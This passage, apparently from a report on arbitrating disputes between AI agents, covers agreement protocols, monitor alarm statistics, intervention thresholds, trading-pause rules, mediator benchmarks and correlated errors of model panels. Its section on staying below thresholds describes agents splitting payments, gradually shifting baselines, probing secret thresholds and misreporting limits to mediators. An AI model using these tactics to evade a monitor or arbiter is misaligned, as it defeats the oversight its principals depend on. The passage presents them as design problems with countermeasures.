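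The draft specification on the Legal Context Protocol site, which the AAA maintains jointly with Integra Ledger, sets out four levels. At the first, the agent finds the terms and accepts them by going ahead. The second adds a *hash*, a short code that a standard formula computes from the document. Changing a single word produces a different hash, so a hash in the transaction record shows which version of the terms applied. At the third, the agent signs its acceptance digitally. The fourth connects the transaction to outside services such as arbitration or escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the seller performs.

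In the hotel dispute, a level-one record would not help much if the hotel later changed its cancellation policy. The arbiter could use a hash to confirm which policy applied, provided someone had kept both the hash and the original document, since the text can't be recovered from the hash. The hash also needs to be stored outside the hotel's control, such as in the payment record, or the hotel could replace it along with the terms.

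The protocol does not dictate the terms of an agreement or determine whether it is enforceable, as National Law Review points out. The protocol's site lists spending limits and the scope of an agent's authority as matters for other systems, such as those run by payment companies. A signature can therefore show that the traveller's agent accepted the hotel's terms without showing that the traveller had allowed it to.

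The Legal Context Protocol also doesn't check performance. Its *Level 4* page mentions separate software that "observes promise against delivery" and recommends it for large numbers of cheap transactions, where a dispute would cost more than it was worth. For larger deals, the parties can name an arbitration service, its rules and a place whose law applies. They still need a procedure for the case itself, which is the subject of the draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. The Legal Context Protocol therefore gives an arbiter plenty of evidence of what the parties agreed, but very little of whether they kept to it.

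### What the parties keep to themselves

Records are little help with facts that only one party knows, such as the highest price it would pay. Suppose one agent wants to buy an hour of processor time that is worth $10 to its principal, and another would sell for anything above $4. A mediator asks both for their limits and proposes the price halfway between. If both tell the truth, the price is $7 and each side gains $3. If the buyer claims its limit is $6, the price falls to $5 and the buyer gains $5. But the seller has the same incentive to lie. If it also claims to need at least $9, the reported limits no longer overlap and the mediator sees no possible deal, although a sale would have made the two sides $6 better off in total.

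Misreporting works here because the mediator sets the price directly from what each side claims. If the arbiter were a program that took sealed bids, neither side would see the other's limit, but each would still have a reason to misstate its own unless the pricing rule also changed.

Disclosure can also create value. *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one agent wants to hang a picture and another a mirror. Each knows only how to do this with a hammer and a nail. The first has a hammer and a screw, and the second has the only nail. If they bargain over the nail and hammer alone, one of them cannot hang its item.

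The mediator has a screwdriver and knows that a screw can hold up a mirror. In the first round, the agents reveal only their goals, and the mediator cannot find a solution. Once they also reveal what they own, it proposes that the first agent give its screw to the second, which can then use the mediator's screwdriver to hang the mirror. The second agent no longer needs its nail, so it can give it to the first, which already has a hammer. Both reach their goals, and neither gives up anything it needs under the new plan.

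The mediator had to know about the screw and the nail to find this settlement, and each agent had kept its knowledge hidden from the other. But pooling their knowledge would not have been enough, because neither agent had a screwdriver or knew that one would help. Trescak and colleagues changed an older example, in which the agents had everything they needed between them, to show what an expert mediator could add.

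Their procedure continues in rounds. If both agents reject a proposal, the mediator records their reasons and tries again. If only one rejects it, the two negotiate over a modified version. Mediation fails when the mediator has no solution and neither agent has anything new to reveal. A cautious agent can offer its least important possessions first rather than disclose everything at the start. But an agent that holds back too much may end the process early.

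The example is a worked illustration, not an experiment, and its agents are unusually cooperative. They believe whatever the mediator tells them and give away anything they do not need when another agent asks, and the researchers assume the nail's owner will not sabotage the deal. A more selfish agent might notice that the picture cannot go up without its nail and demand something in return. The first agent would then have been better off hiding how badly it needed the nail, and perhaps the screw as well, until it had a firm promise.

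The main risk of disclosure is that information that helps a mediator find a settlement can also help the other side take a larger share of it. The risk remains even if the agents share the information only with the mediator. A mediator that learns that a buyer would pay $10 may propose a price close to $10, and if mediation fails and the same program then acts as arbiter, that information is hard to exclude from its decision. Trescak and colleagues' system limits one part of this risk by keeping general knowledge for later cases, such as how to hang a mirror, but not facts about particular agents.

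A party that withholds its agent's prompt to protect its bargaining position also makes the arbiter less likely to blame the right agent. The prompt is often both the first thing an arbiter needs and the place where the agent's principal wrote down the highest acceptable price. Chen and colleagues measured how much worse a judge does without such material. With complete logs, their main method named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the inputs that the agents had received, including instructions and messages from other agents, it named the right agent in 56% and the right step in 19%.

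Showing the prompts to the arbiter but not to the other side would avoid part of this trade-off. Principals could also borrow the use of hashes from the Legal Context Protocol. Before a negotiation, each would deposit a hash of its agent's instructions with a third party, and it would show the arbiter the instructions only if a dispute arose. The arbiter could then confirm that nobody had rewritten them. It still could not tell whether a stated limit was sincere, and a principal that expected the arbiter to read its prompt might include a false limit from the start.

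## Setting the threshold for intervening

An arbiter seldom has complete evidence while the agents are still acting. For example, it may detect that two agents keep overwriting each other's files but be unable to tell whether this will harm anyone. It therefore has to decide how likely harm must be before it intervenes.

### The cost of acting and the cost of doing nothing

Suppose a dispute will do harm with probability p if the arbiter leaves it alone, and the harm will cost L. Intervening costs C and averts a share r of the loss. If the arbiter does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it steps in, it pays C whatever happens and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L, because intervention does not avert everything. Stepping in is cheaper when:

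C + p(1 − r)L < pL

This simplifies to prL > C, so the arbiter should intervene when:

p > C / (rL)

For example, two agents are changing the same customer records, and a clash between their changes would cost $1,000 to repair. Pausing both agents costs $40 in lost work and prevents 80% of the damage. Pausing is worthwhile when the risk of a clash is above 40 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 5%. At a 10% risk, leaving the agents alone would cost $100 on average, while pausing them would cost $60, which is the $40 in lost work plus 10% of the remaining $200 in damage.

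The threshold is low here because the pause costs little compared with the damage. If the possible loss were only $45, the pause would save at most $36, which is less than it costs, so the arbiter should stay out even if it were certain of harm. The threshold also depends on the share of the damage that the pause can prevent, which is easy to overlook. If the arbiter arrives too late to prevent more than 40% of the damage, the risk must be at least 10% to justify the same pause.

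The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the $40 cost may fall on a principal whose agent did nothing wrong. An arbiter that owes each party fair treatment might count such costs more heavily, which would raise the threshold.

### What an alarm is worth

To use the formula, the arbiter has to estimate p for each dispute, often from a monitor's alarm. A monitor might catch 90% of harmful disputes and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a dispute it flags is harmful then depends on the *base rate*, the share of all disputes that are harmful. The table shows the results for 10,000 disputes at two base rates.

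| | 2% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful disputes flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless disputes flagged | 490 of 9,800 | about 500 of 9,990 |
| Chance of harm after one alarm | 27% | 1.8% |
| Chance of harm after two independent alarms | 87% | 24% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but when harmful disputes are rare, even a small error rate among the many harmless ones produces far more false alarms than true ones. With a threshold of 5%, one alarm justifies the $40 pause in the first column but not in the second. One alarm is enough only when the base rate of harmful disputes is above about 0.3%.

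An arbiter can estimate the base rate by having people check a random sample of past disputes, much as Geiger and Halfaker did with the Wikipedia reverts. It should not rely on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless disputes. On such a set, about 95% of this monitor's alarms would be correct, but that figure is a poor guide to how the monitor would perform in use.

A second alarm raises the chance of harm from 1.8% to 24% only if the two monitors make mistakes independently. They rarely do, because they often read the same log or run on the same model, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Two monitors that counted reversals would both have flagged the Wikipedia bots that kept adding and removing notices about locked pages. Suppose half of the harmless disputes that set off the first monitor also set off the second, which still catches 90% of the harmful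 ones. Two alarms would then mean only a 3% chance of harm, and the arbiter should still stay out. A second monitor is therefore more useful if it draws on different evidence, for example by tracking spending while the first reads messages.

### Checking the same dispute repeatedly

An arbiter that checks a dispute repeatedly as it develops has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64%.

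*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in a related task, detecting when a model that grades other models' answers has started to grade differently. One method compared recent grades with earlier ones after every new observation, each time with a 5% error rate and no correction for repeated testing. In runs with no change, it raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other. A *sequential test*, which accounts for repeated testing, did so in 3% of runs and still caught 83% to 100% of real changes, depending on the dataset and the type of change. The uncorrected method seemed quicker, but its alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other.

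*E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) applies sequential testing to programs that score an agent's work step by step. In a dispute, the arbiter would keep a running score that starts at 1. After each check, it would multiply the score by the probability of that result in a harmful dispute divided by its probability in a harmless one. With the monitor above, an alarm multiplies the score by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and a quiet check multiplies it by about 0.105 (10% divided by 95%). The arbiter would step in when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest rate of false alarms it will accept. If α is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

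One alarm raises the score to 18, just short of the threshold. A second alarm in a row raises it to 324, which is enough to intervene. An alarm, a quiet check and another alarm bring it to about 34, which is also enough.

The false-alarm rate stays below α however long the arbiter watches. In a harmless dispute, the score behaves like money staked on a series of fair bets, because on average each check leaves it unchanged:

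0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105 ≈ 1

Under Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a trigger level estimated from past cases can be less cautious and catch more failures, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability, because those cases may be unrepresentative.

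A false-alarm rate of 5% is different from a 5% chance of harm, so the arbiter also needs to know the base rate of harmful disputes. If only 0.1% of disputes are harmful, a score of 20 corresponds to a 2% chance of harm. The arbiter would need a score of about 53 to reach the 5% threshold for the $40 pause. Multiplying the results of successive checks also assumes that the checks are independent. A monitor that keeps rereading the same misleading message will raise the score without adding evidence.

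A simpler safeguard is to require a signal to persist, as the collusion experiment in *Institutional AI* did before suspension. If the monitor's errors are independent, any given three consecutive checks will all raise alarms in about 1 in 8,000 harmless disputes, but in only 73% of harmful ones. The arbiter also has to wait for three checks in every case.

Waiting for more evidence makes less sense when the first signal is extreme. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) considers a company below its standards if its shares average less than $1 over 30 trading days, and then gives it six months to recover. According to Mondaq's *SEC Approves NYSE And NYSE American $0.25 Minimum Trading Price*, from July 2027 the exchange will also suspend a stock immediately if it closes below 25 cents even once. The exchange considers stocks that cheap prone to manipulation and unlikely to recover, so more evidence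 would rarely change its decision.

The arbiter also needs a rule for when to stop intervening. If it paused the agents whenever the estimated risk rose above 5% and released them whenever it fell below 5%, an estimate that wavered between 4% and 6% would make it stop and restart their work repeatedly. It can avoid this by releasing them only when the estimate falls below a lower level, such as 2%. Engineers call the gap between the two levels *hysteresis*. A wide gap suits agents that lose a lot of work each time they stop, while a narrow one is better if keeping them stopped does more harm. The NYSE uses a different safeguard, requiring a company to bring both its current share price and its average back above $1 before it can leave the exchange's process, so one day above $1 is not enough.

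### Trading pauses on US stock exchanges

US stock exchanges, where computers place many of the orders, combine several of these methods to stop sudden price swings. After the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, they drew up the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan, which has operated permanently since 2019. It blocks trades outside a band around each stock's recent price and pauses trading in a stock if its quotes stay at the edge of the band.

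The band is centred on a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The width of the band depends on the stock. Tier 1 consists of the stocks in two major indexes, the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and some exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these widths:

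| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the widths double for all stocks except Tier 2 stocks above $3.

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore normally trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, or the highest bid rises to $26.25, the stock enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders at that price. If any remain, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Operating Committee. A stock that is still paused in the last ten minutes of the day does not return to normal trading before the close. This makes late pauses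 more disruptive, which is a good reason for wider bands at that time, though it may not have been the exchanges' reason.

In 2025, there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, so the 15-second wait avoided roughly nine pauses out of ten. Waiting does little harm because the band already blocks trades at worse prices. An arbiter for agents could copy this by blocking only the disputed action, such as a payment, while it waits to see whether the agents settle. The counts don't measure how many of the pauses did any good, since real news about a company can make its price stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds.

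Using one threshold for every stock would cause many needless pauses, because some stocks' prices swing much more than others. Even with a 10% band, Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more, excluding funds, accounted for about 65% of pauses in 2025 but only 41% of securities.

The plan leaves a more ambiguous signal to human judgement. In a "straddle state", either the highest bid is below the band while the lowest asking price is inside it, or the lowest asking price is above the band while the highest bid is inside it. The listing exchange can choose to pause trading if the stock is also behaving abnormally. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, and the LULD Operating Committee regards them mainly as a sign that few people are offering to trade, especially just after the market opens. An automatic pause for each one would have stopped trading about 100 times as often as the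 limit states did.

Nasdaq and NYSE Arca plan to begin overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). The joint industry plan's overnight rules are quite different. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the lower limit 20% below the lower of the day's closing price and a later price from that evening, and the upper limit 20% above the higher of the two. These limits stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not trigger a pause. The listing exchange can still halt a stock, but it then cannot reopen until the night session ends.

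These rules allow larger swings before anyone steps in, and they leave the decision on the most disruptive measure to a person. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges acknowledged that the bands could still stop some prices from adjusting to new information, but judged that protecting investors from freak prices outweighed this drawback when few people were trading.

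### Stepping in too early or too late

The formula covers only two choices, stepping in now or never, but an arbiter can also wait. Suppose the risk of harm is 10% in the example of the two agents with the customer records. If the arbiter waits one round, 70% of such disputes will settle by themselves, and all the harmful ones will be among the remaining 30%. Waiting avoids the $40 cost of a pause in 70% of cases, which saves an average of $28 per dispute.

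The arbiter should wait if a pause after one round would still avert 80% of the damage. But if some of the damage would be permanent by then and a pause would avert only 40%, waiting would add an average of $40 in damage (10% × (80% − 40%) × $1,000) and save only $28, so the arbiter should step in at once. The two options break even if a later pause would avert 52% of the damage.

Agents can sometimes settle a dispute themselves if given more time, but some of their actions are hard or impossible to undo. In the shared-fork experiment, Gemini's agents needed only two more rounds of messages to avoid deadlock. An arbiter can do little, however, once an agent has deleted the only copy of a file. Exchanges have rules for cancelling some mistaken trades, but an agent's payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

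A cheap, temporary hold can make the choice easier. Suppose blocking the disputed change for a minute costs $2 and gives the arbiter time to find out whether the dispute is harmful, so it pays for the $40 pause only when it needs one. The hold is worthwhile if the risk of harm is above about 0.3%, so even the 1.8% risk after one alarm in the rare-harm case would justify it.

Researchers have begun testing whether language models can judge when to speak up. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) had models mediate six simulated negotiations based on teaching materials from Harvard Law School. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, who were accommodating, conflict-avoidant, competitive, or given no set style. GPT-4.1 played two versions of the mediator. The generic version used simple prompts to decide when and how to intervene. The "social" version looked for misunderstandings,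 negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, then spoke if a score for the need to intervene passed a threshold.

The researchers ran each negotiation five times in every condition. They measured the change in agreement between the first ten turns and the last ten, in percentage points:

| Parties | No mediator | Generic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
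| Avoiding conflict | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The social version added about 3.8 points compared with no mediator when the parties were accommodating or competing, but parties who avoided conflict did better without a mediator. Those parties tended to settle easy topics first, and an interruption may have pushed them towards the hard ones too soon. In the formula, r was negative for them, so no level of risk would have justified that intervention.

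Each average covers only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also scored the agreement it had mediated, although human judges agreed with its ranking in 91% of the excerpt pairs they compared. The social mediator responded faster to falling agreement in all four conditions, but the results do not show that responding faster helped. When Liu and colleagues tried three models as the social mediator in one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 4 responded fastest and achieved the smallest gain in agreement, while o4-mini was slowest and achieved the largest.

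*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, also found that quick responses were not enough. The researchers tested eight models as mediators on 40 conflicts adapted from real disputes, with 15 versions of each, for 4,800 mediated runs. After each turn by a party, the mediator chose whether to speak. The researchers scored how soon it spoke after agreement fell, with 100 for an immediate response and 0 for none within ten turns. They also measured how much of the disagreement left in an unmediated run the mediator removed.

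Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B tied for the highest speed score, 84.6, but removed the least disagreement, 19.9% and 15.7% respectively. Yun and colleagues concluded that these two models intervened too often without changing much. GPT-5.4-mini scored 79.9 for speed and removed 34.4%, the most of any model. The slowest model, Nemotron-3-120B, also did poorly, removing only 20.4%. Interventions worked better early in a dispute when the parties were competitive or emotional, and later when there were three parties or a long history.

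The benchmark provides little evidence about needless intervention, because it includes only conflicts that ended in deadlock in all three trial runs without a mediator. An arbiter in ordinary use would also face many disputes that were about to settle.

Models do badly when they have to find the moment a conflict begins. *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 158 artificial ten-turn conversations between people from different cultures. The models had to choose the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct turn was always between the third and the eighth, so a random guess among those six would be right about 17% of the time. The models were right 11% to 36% of the time. Five of the six chose too early a turn in at least 64% of conversations, and the turns they chose contained fewer signs of conflict than the others did. Asking the models to reason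 step by step made five of them less accurate.

These were older and mostly small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training on similar conversations raised the accuracy of three of them to 92–98%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers defined the correct turn as the one at which they had told the simulated speakers to start disagreeing. The trained models may have learned to recognise how that instruction changed the conversation, much as the blame-assigning models learned to spot inserted errors.

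The experiment also shows how early intervention can look better than it is. If a model stepped in before the scripted disagreement, the simulation continued without the disagreement, and the speakers then appeared more tolerant. Lee and colleagues found that each untrained model's badly timed interventions scored higher than its well-timed ones. An arbiter's record can mislead in the same way if it counts every quiet outcome after an intervention as a success. To measure its effect, the arbiter would have to leave a random selection of low-risk disputes alone and compare the results.

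### Staying just below a published threshold

Agents that know the threshold can adjust their behaviour to stay below it. If an arbiter reviews every payment above $1,000, an agent can split a payment of $4,500 into five of $900. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it has learned from experience that smaller payments go through faster.

A party can also change a measurement without changing what it is supposed to reflect. The NYSE delayed its 25-cent rule until July 2027 partly to give companies time for reverse stock splits. In a reverse split, a company whose shares trade at 20 cents can merge every ten shares into one, and the new shares should trade at about $2 even though the business is worth no more. The exchange allows this, but an arbiter that relied on share price to identify failing companies would learn less from the price after a split.

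Another weakness of thresholds that move with recent behaviour is that an agent can shift them by changing its behaviour gradually. If a $25 stock rose steadily by 1% a minute, it would stay about 2.5% above its five-minute average and remain inside a 5% band, even with the delay in updating the reference price. After an hour it would cost about $45. The two Amazon booksellers' programs would have passed a similar check by accident. They raised their prices by about 27% a day, so an alarm for daily increases above 30% would not have gone off even when the price reached $23.7 million.

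An arbiter can counter gradual changes by comparing current behaviour with a fixed starting point as well as a recent average. The overnight trading bands do this by staying in place until morning. The arbiter can detect split payments by adding up everything an agent sends to the same recipient over a day or a month. Agents can still spread payments over longer periods or use several recipients, and each extra check will flag more innocent activity.

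Randomly checking cases below the threshold makes evasion less attractive. If an agent gains $30 by breaking a rule and its principal pays $600 when the arbiter catches it, breaking the rule loses money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 5%. This works only if the agent or its principal takes the penalty into account, and a principal with many agents under different names may be hard to penalise.

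The arbiter could also keep the exact threshold secret, or publish a range and choose a point within it at random for each case. Agents could still estimate a secret threshold by trying different amounts and seeing which ones trigger a review. Honest principals would find it harder to plan, and a party that lost a case would have trouble checking whether the arbiter had treated it like everyone else. A random choice within a published range avoids some of this unfairness if the arbiter records each draw and lets the parties inspect it later.

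Agents can also exploit a threshold by deliberately triggering an intervention to delay a rival. The LULD plan gives traders some protection against this. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, a trader cannot put a stock into a limit state with a single "odd lot", an order smaller than the standard trading unit. An arbiter for agents could similarly require a small deposit with each complaint and keep it if the complaint proved groundless. The deposit would have to be low enough that an agent could still afford to bring a genuine claim for a few dollars.

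## Choosing who judges: code, a model, a person or a panel

A threshold that calls for a ruling within seconds is of little use if the only judge is a person who answers the next morning. Speed is only one of the differences between the possible judges:

| Judge | Speed | Cost of a ruling | Consistency | Vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Milliseconds | Almost nothing | Same ruling whenever the inputs are the same | Only if someone has turned them into exact rules |
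| Model | Seconds to minutes | Usually cents | Can vary with the wording or between runs | Can answer them, but with errors that are hard to predict |
| Person | Minutes to days | Several dollars | Varies between people and with tiredness | Usually the best choice |
| Panel | As slow as its slowest member | Total for all members | Steadier, if members make different mistakes | Depends on its members |

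In the hotel dispute, code can check whether the bill for both nights was under $200, but it can check whether the room was "near" the conference only if the parties have agreed on a distance. Designers can make many vague questions exact in this way, but the exact version may not capture what the parties meant. For example, a hotel 900 metres away would pass a one-kilometre test even if a motorway made it hard to reach the conference on foot.

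A sensible arrangement uses code for whatever the parties have defined exactly, a model for most of the rest, and a person when the model's confidence is low or the possible loss is large. How well this works depends on each judge's weaknesses.

### A program that splits the difference

*A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes a demonstration arbiter that sets prices and is made entirely of ordinary code. Language-model agents still look for products and talk to sellers, but they cannot agree on a binding price. The buyer's side records what it wants and a private spending ceiling, which nobody can change afterwards. Each seller has a small program that submits the lowest price it will accept as a sealed bid, so the seller's language model never sets the bid.

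Call the buyer's ceiling B and the seller's floor S. The arbiter first works out an upper limit, U, which is either B or the seller's catalogue price, whichever is lower. If S is above U, it reports that no agreement is possible. Otherwise, it chooses the price p that makes this product as large as possible:

(U − p) × (p − S)

The first bracket is the buyer's gain and the second is the seller's. Choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains is called the *Nash bargaining solution*, after the mathematician John Nash. At the best price, a small change in p no longer increases the product, so its slope is zero:

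(U − p) − (p − S) = 0

p = (U + S) / 2

The answer is the midpoint because the two gains always add up to U − S, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.

In Cognizant's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller would accept $910, and the buyer would pay up to $1,000. U is therefore $1,000 and the price is $955. Each side gains $45, and the product of the gains is 2,025. At a price of $940, the buyer would gain $60 and the seller $30, and the product would be 1,800. If the buyer's ceiling were $900, there would be no deal.

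Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only the product rule meets them all. Two of them settle Cognizant's example. The rule should not waste any possible gain, so the gains must add up to $90, and it should treat parties in identical positions identically, so each must get $45. The other two matter when the gains are not simple sums of money. For instance, a seller close to bankruptcy may value its first $20 of profit much more than its next $20, and the product rule would then usually favour a price other than the midpoint.

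The catalogue price also affects how much each side gains. If it were $960, U would be $960 and the sale price $935, so a buyer willing to pay $1,000 would be $65 better off and the seller only $25. This split is reasonable if the buyer could have paid the catalogue price anyway. But it gives the seller a reason to list a higher catalogue price, since raising it from $960 to $1,050 would earn the seller another $20.

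Cognizant acknowledges that either side can benefit from misstating its limit, as in the earlier example of the mediator that proposed a halfway price for processor time. It also warns that the final price can reveal private information. In fact, a buyer that set a ceiling of $1,000 and received an offer of $955 can calculate the seller's floor exactly:

2 × $955 − $1,000 = $910

The buyer sees the offer before approving it, so it can learn the floor without buying anything. If the floor stays the same, it can set a ceiling of $910 next time and pay no more. A later hotel-booking demonstration, Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking to stop agents from probing for the hotel's lowest price. This prevents a buyer from raising its ceiling gradually until the hotel accepts, but a single successful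 offer still reveals the floor.

The program considers only price, so it cannot weigh cancellation terms or quality, or judge whether the hotel delivered what it promised. Cognizant calls the later version "a minimum viable implementation" and expects that trusted third-party companies would have to run such arbiters. Both demonstrations show that code can keep a language model from agreeing to a price its principal never authorised, but neither measures how the arbiter performs with real buyers and sellers.

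### A fixed procedure and a mediating model

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* compared code with a model on the same conflict in a simulated power grid. Two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to agree on how to use two diesel generators and two batteries. The cost agent favored running the generators and discharging the batteries when grid power was expensive. The resilience agent favored saving fuel and charging the batteries in case of an outage. The researchers chose an hour when the agents disagreed about both the generators and the batteries.

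The agents either negotiated directly, sent their proposals to a mediating model that suggested compromises, or sent them to a fixed procedure that calculated compromises with code. In each round, the procedure took a weighted average of the two proposals, x₁ and x₂:

compromise = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Both weights were 1 in the first round. After that, each agent's weight was the distance from its first proposal to the latest compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise, so an agent that had halved its distance had a weight of 2. If the agents had not agreed after ten rounds, the last compromise became the result. The mediating model also gave cooperative agents more weight.

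The formula was meant to reward flexibility, but it would do nothing if the agents disagreed about a single number. Suppose the cost agent wants 600 kilowatts of diesel power and the resilience agent wants none, so the first compromise is 300. The cost agent comes down to 400, which gives it a weight of 300/100, or 3. The resilience agent goes up to only 100, for a weight of 300/200, or 1.5. The new compromise is still 300:

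(3 × 400 + 1.5 × 100) / 4.5 = 300

The cost agent conceded twice as much but gained nothing by it, because its larger weight only offset its smaller distance from the compromise.

When agents negotiate over at least two things, the formula can reward an agent for conceding on one and holding out on another. Suppose the cost agent first asks for 80 units of diesel power and 30 of battery discharge, while the resilience agent asks for no diesel and 30 units of battery charging. The first compromise is 40 units of diesel and no use of the batteries. The cost agent then accepts 40 units of diesel but still asks for 30 of battery discharge, while the resilience agent moves halfway to the compromise on both. The next compromise is about 29 units of diesel and 5 of battery discharge, so the cost agent has gained some of the battery power it wanted by conceding on diesel. The cost agent in the experiment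 did something similar, cutting its demand for diesel and holding out for the batteries.

The researchers ran 20 trials of each method and plotted one of them, chosen at random. In the plotted trials, direct negotiation took 5 rounds, the mediating model took 9, and the fixed procedure had not produced agreement after 10. In the fixed-procedure trial, the resilience agent refused to switch from charging the batteries to discharging them and became less flexible each round. One trial per method is not enough to show which is fastest.

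The averages over all 20 trials were much closer. The scores below measure how well each agent achieved its goal, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediating model | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods led on average to little or no diesel use and modest battery use. The researchers concluded that more structure made outcomes more consistent and fairer, but left some possible gains unused. The scores support the last point, since both agents did better with direct negotiation than with the fixed procedure. The evidence on fairness is less clear, because the gap between the two agents' average scores was 0.07 with either direct negotiation or the fixed procedure, and 0.12 with the mediating model. However,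 the researchers judged fairness trial by trial, and lopsided results in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the averages for direct negotiation.

Code did not produce better settlements in this simulation, which covered one hour on one grid. On this evidence, the main reason to choose code is that it is predictable and always produces a result by the deadline.

### Why adding more models helps so little

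A designer who does not trust one model can ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose each of three judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right in 89.6%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right in only 80% of cases, the same as a single judge, but the designer pays for three. If their errors coincide completely on half of the cases and are independent on the other half, the majority is right in 84.8% of cases overall.

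Language models' errors overlap a great deal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time.

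To express the loss, Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Statistical methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when given the correct answers.

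The best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. It beat the panel on two other sets of questions, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because Kohli identified the best model after seeing the results, while an arbiter would have to choose one beforehand. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

The same pattern appears in legal questions, which are closer to an arbiter's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer often lost the vote. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

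Forecasts, such as an estimate of the harm a dispute will cause, may be worse still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5.

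Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong in one dataset, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also tended to have more closely correlated errors, so choosing the best available models may make a panel less diverse. A panel of related models may also favour agents from its own family. A panel that hears appeals instead of first complaints has the same problems.

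A split vote can still help an arbiter decide which cases to escalate. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and judged 90.9% of those correctly, which means it judged only 63% of the others correctly. But escalating every split vote would send 68% of cases to a person, and the panel would still be wrong on about one in eleven of the rest.

As with monitors, combining judges that draw on different evidence is probably more useful. In the hotel dispute, code could compare the bill with the budget while a model reads the messages and a person looks at a map.

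### Sharing the work with a human referee

Robot football splits refereeing between software and people. In the RoboCup Small Size League, part of an international robotics competition, teams of up to 11 small autonomous robots play with a golf ball. A ball at the maximum legal speed crosses the top division's 12-metre pitch in under two seconds, so a person would struggle to tell whether a kick was too fast. According to the league's *Rules*, it first allowed automatic referees in 2007 and made them mandatory in 2018.

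The automatic referee handles offences that the rules define by measurement:

| Offence | Limit |
|---|---|
| Kicking the ball too fast | 6.5 metres per second |
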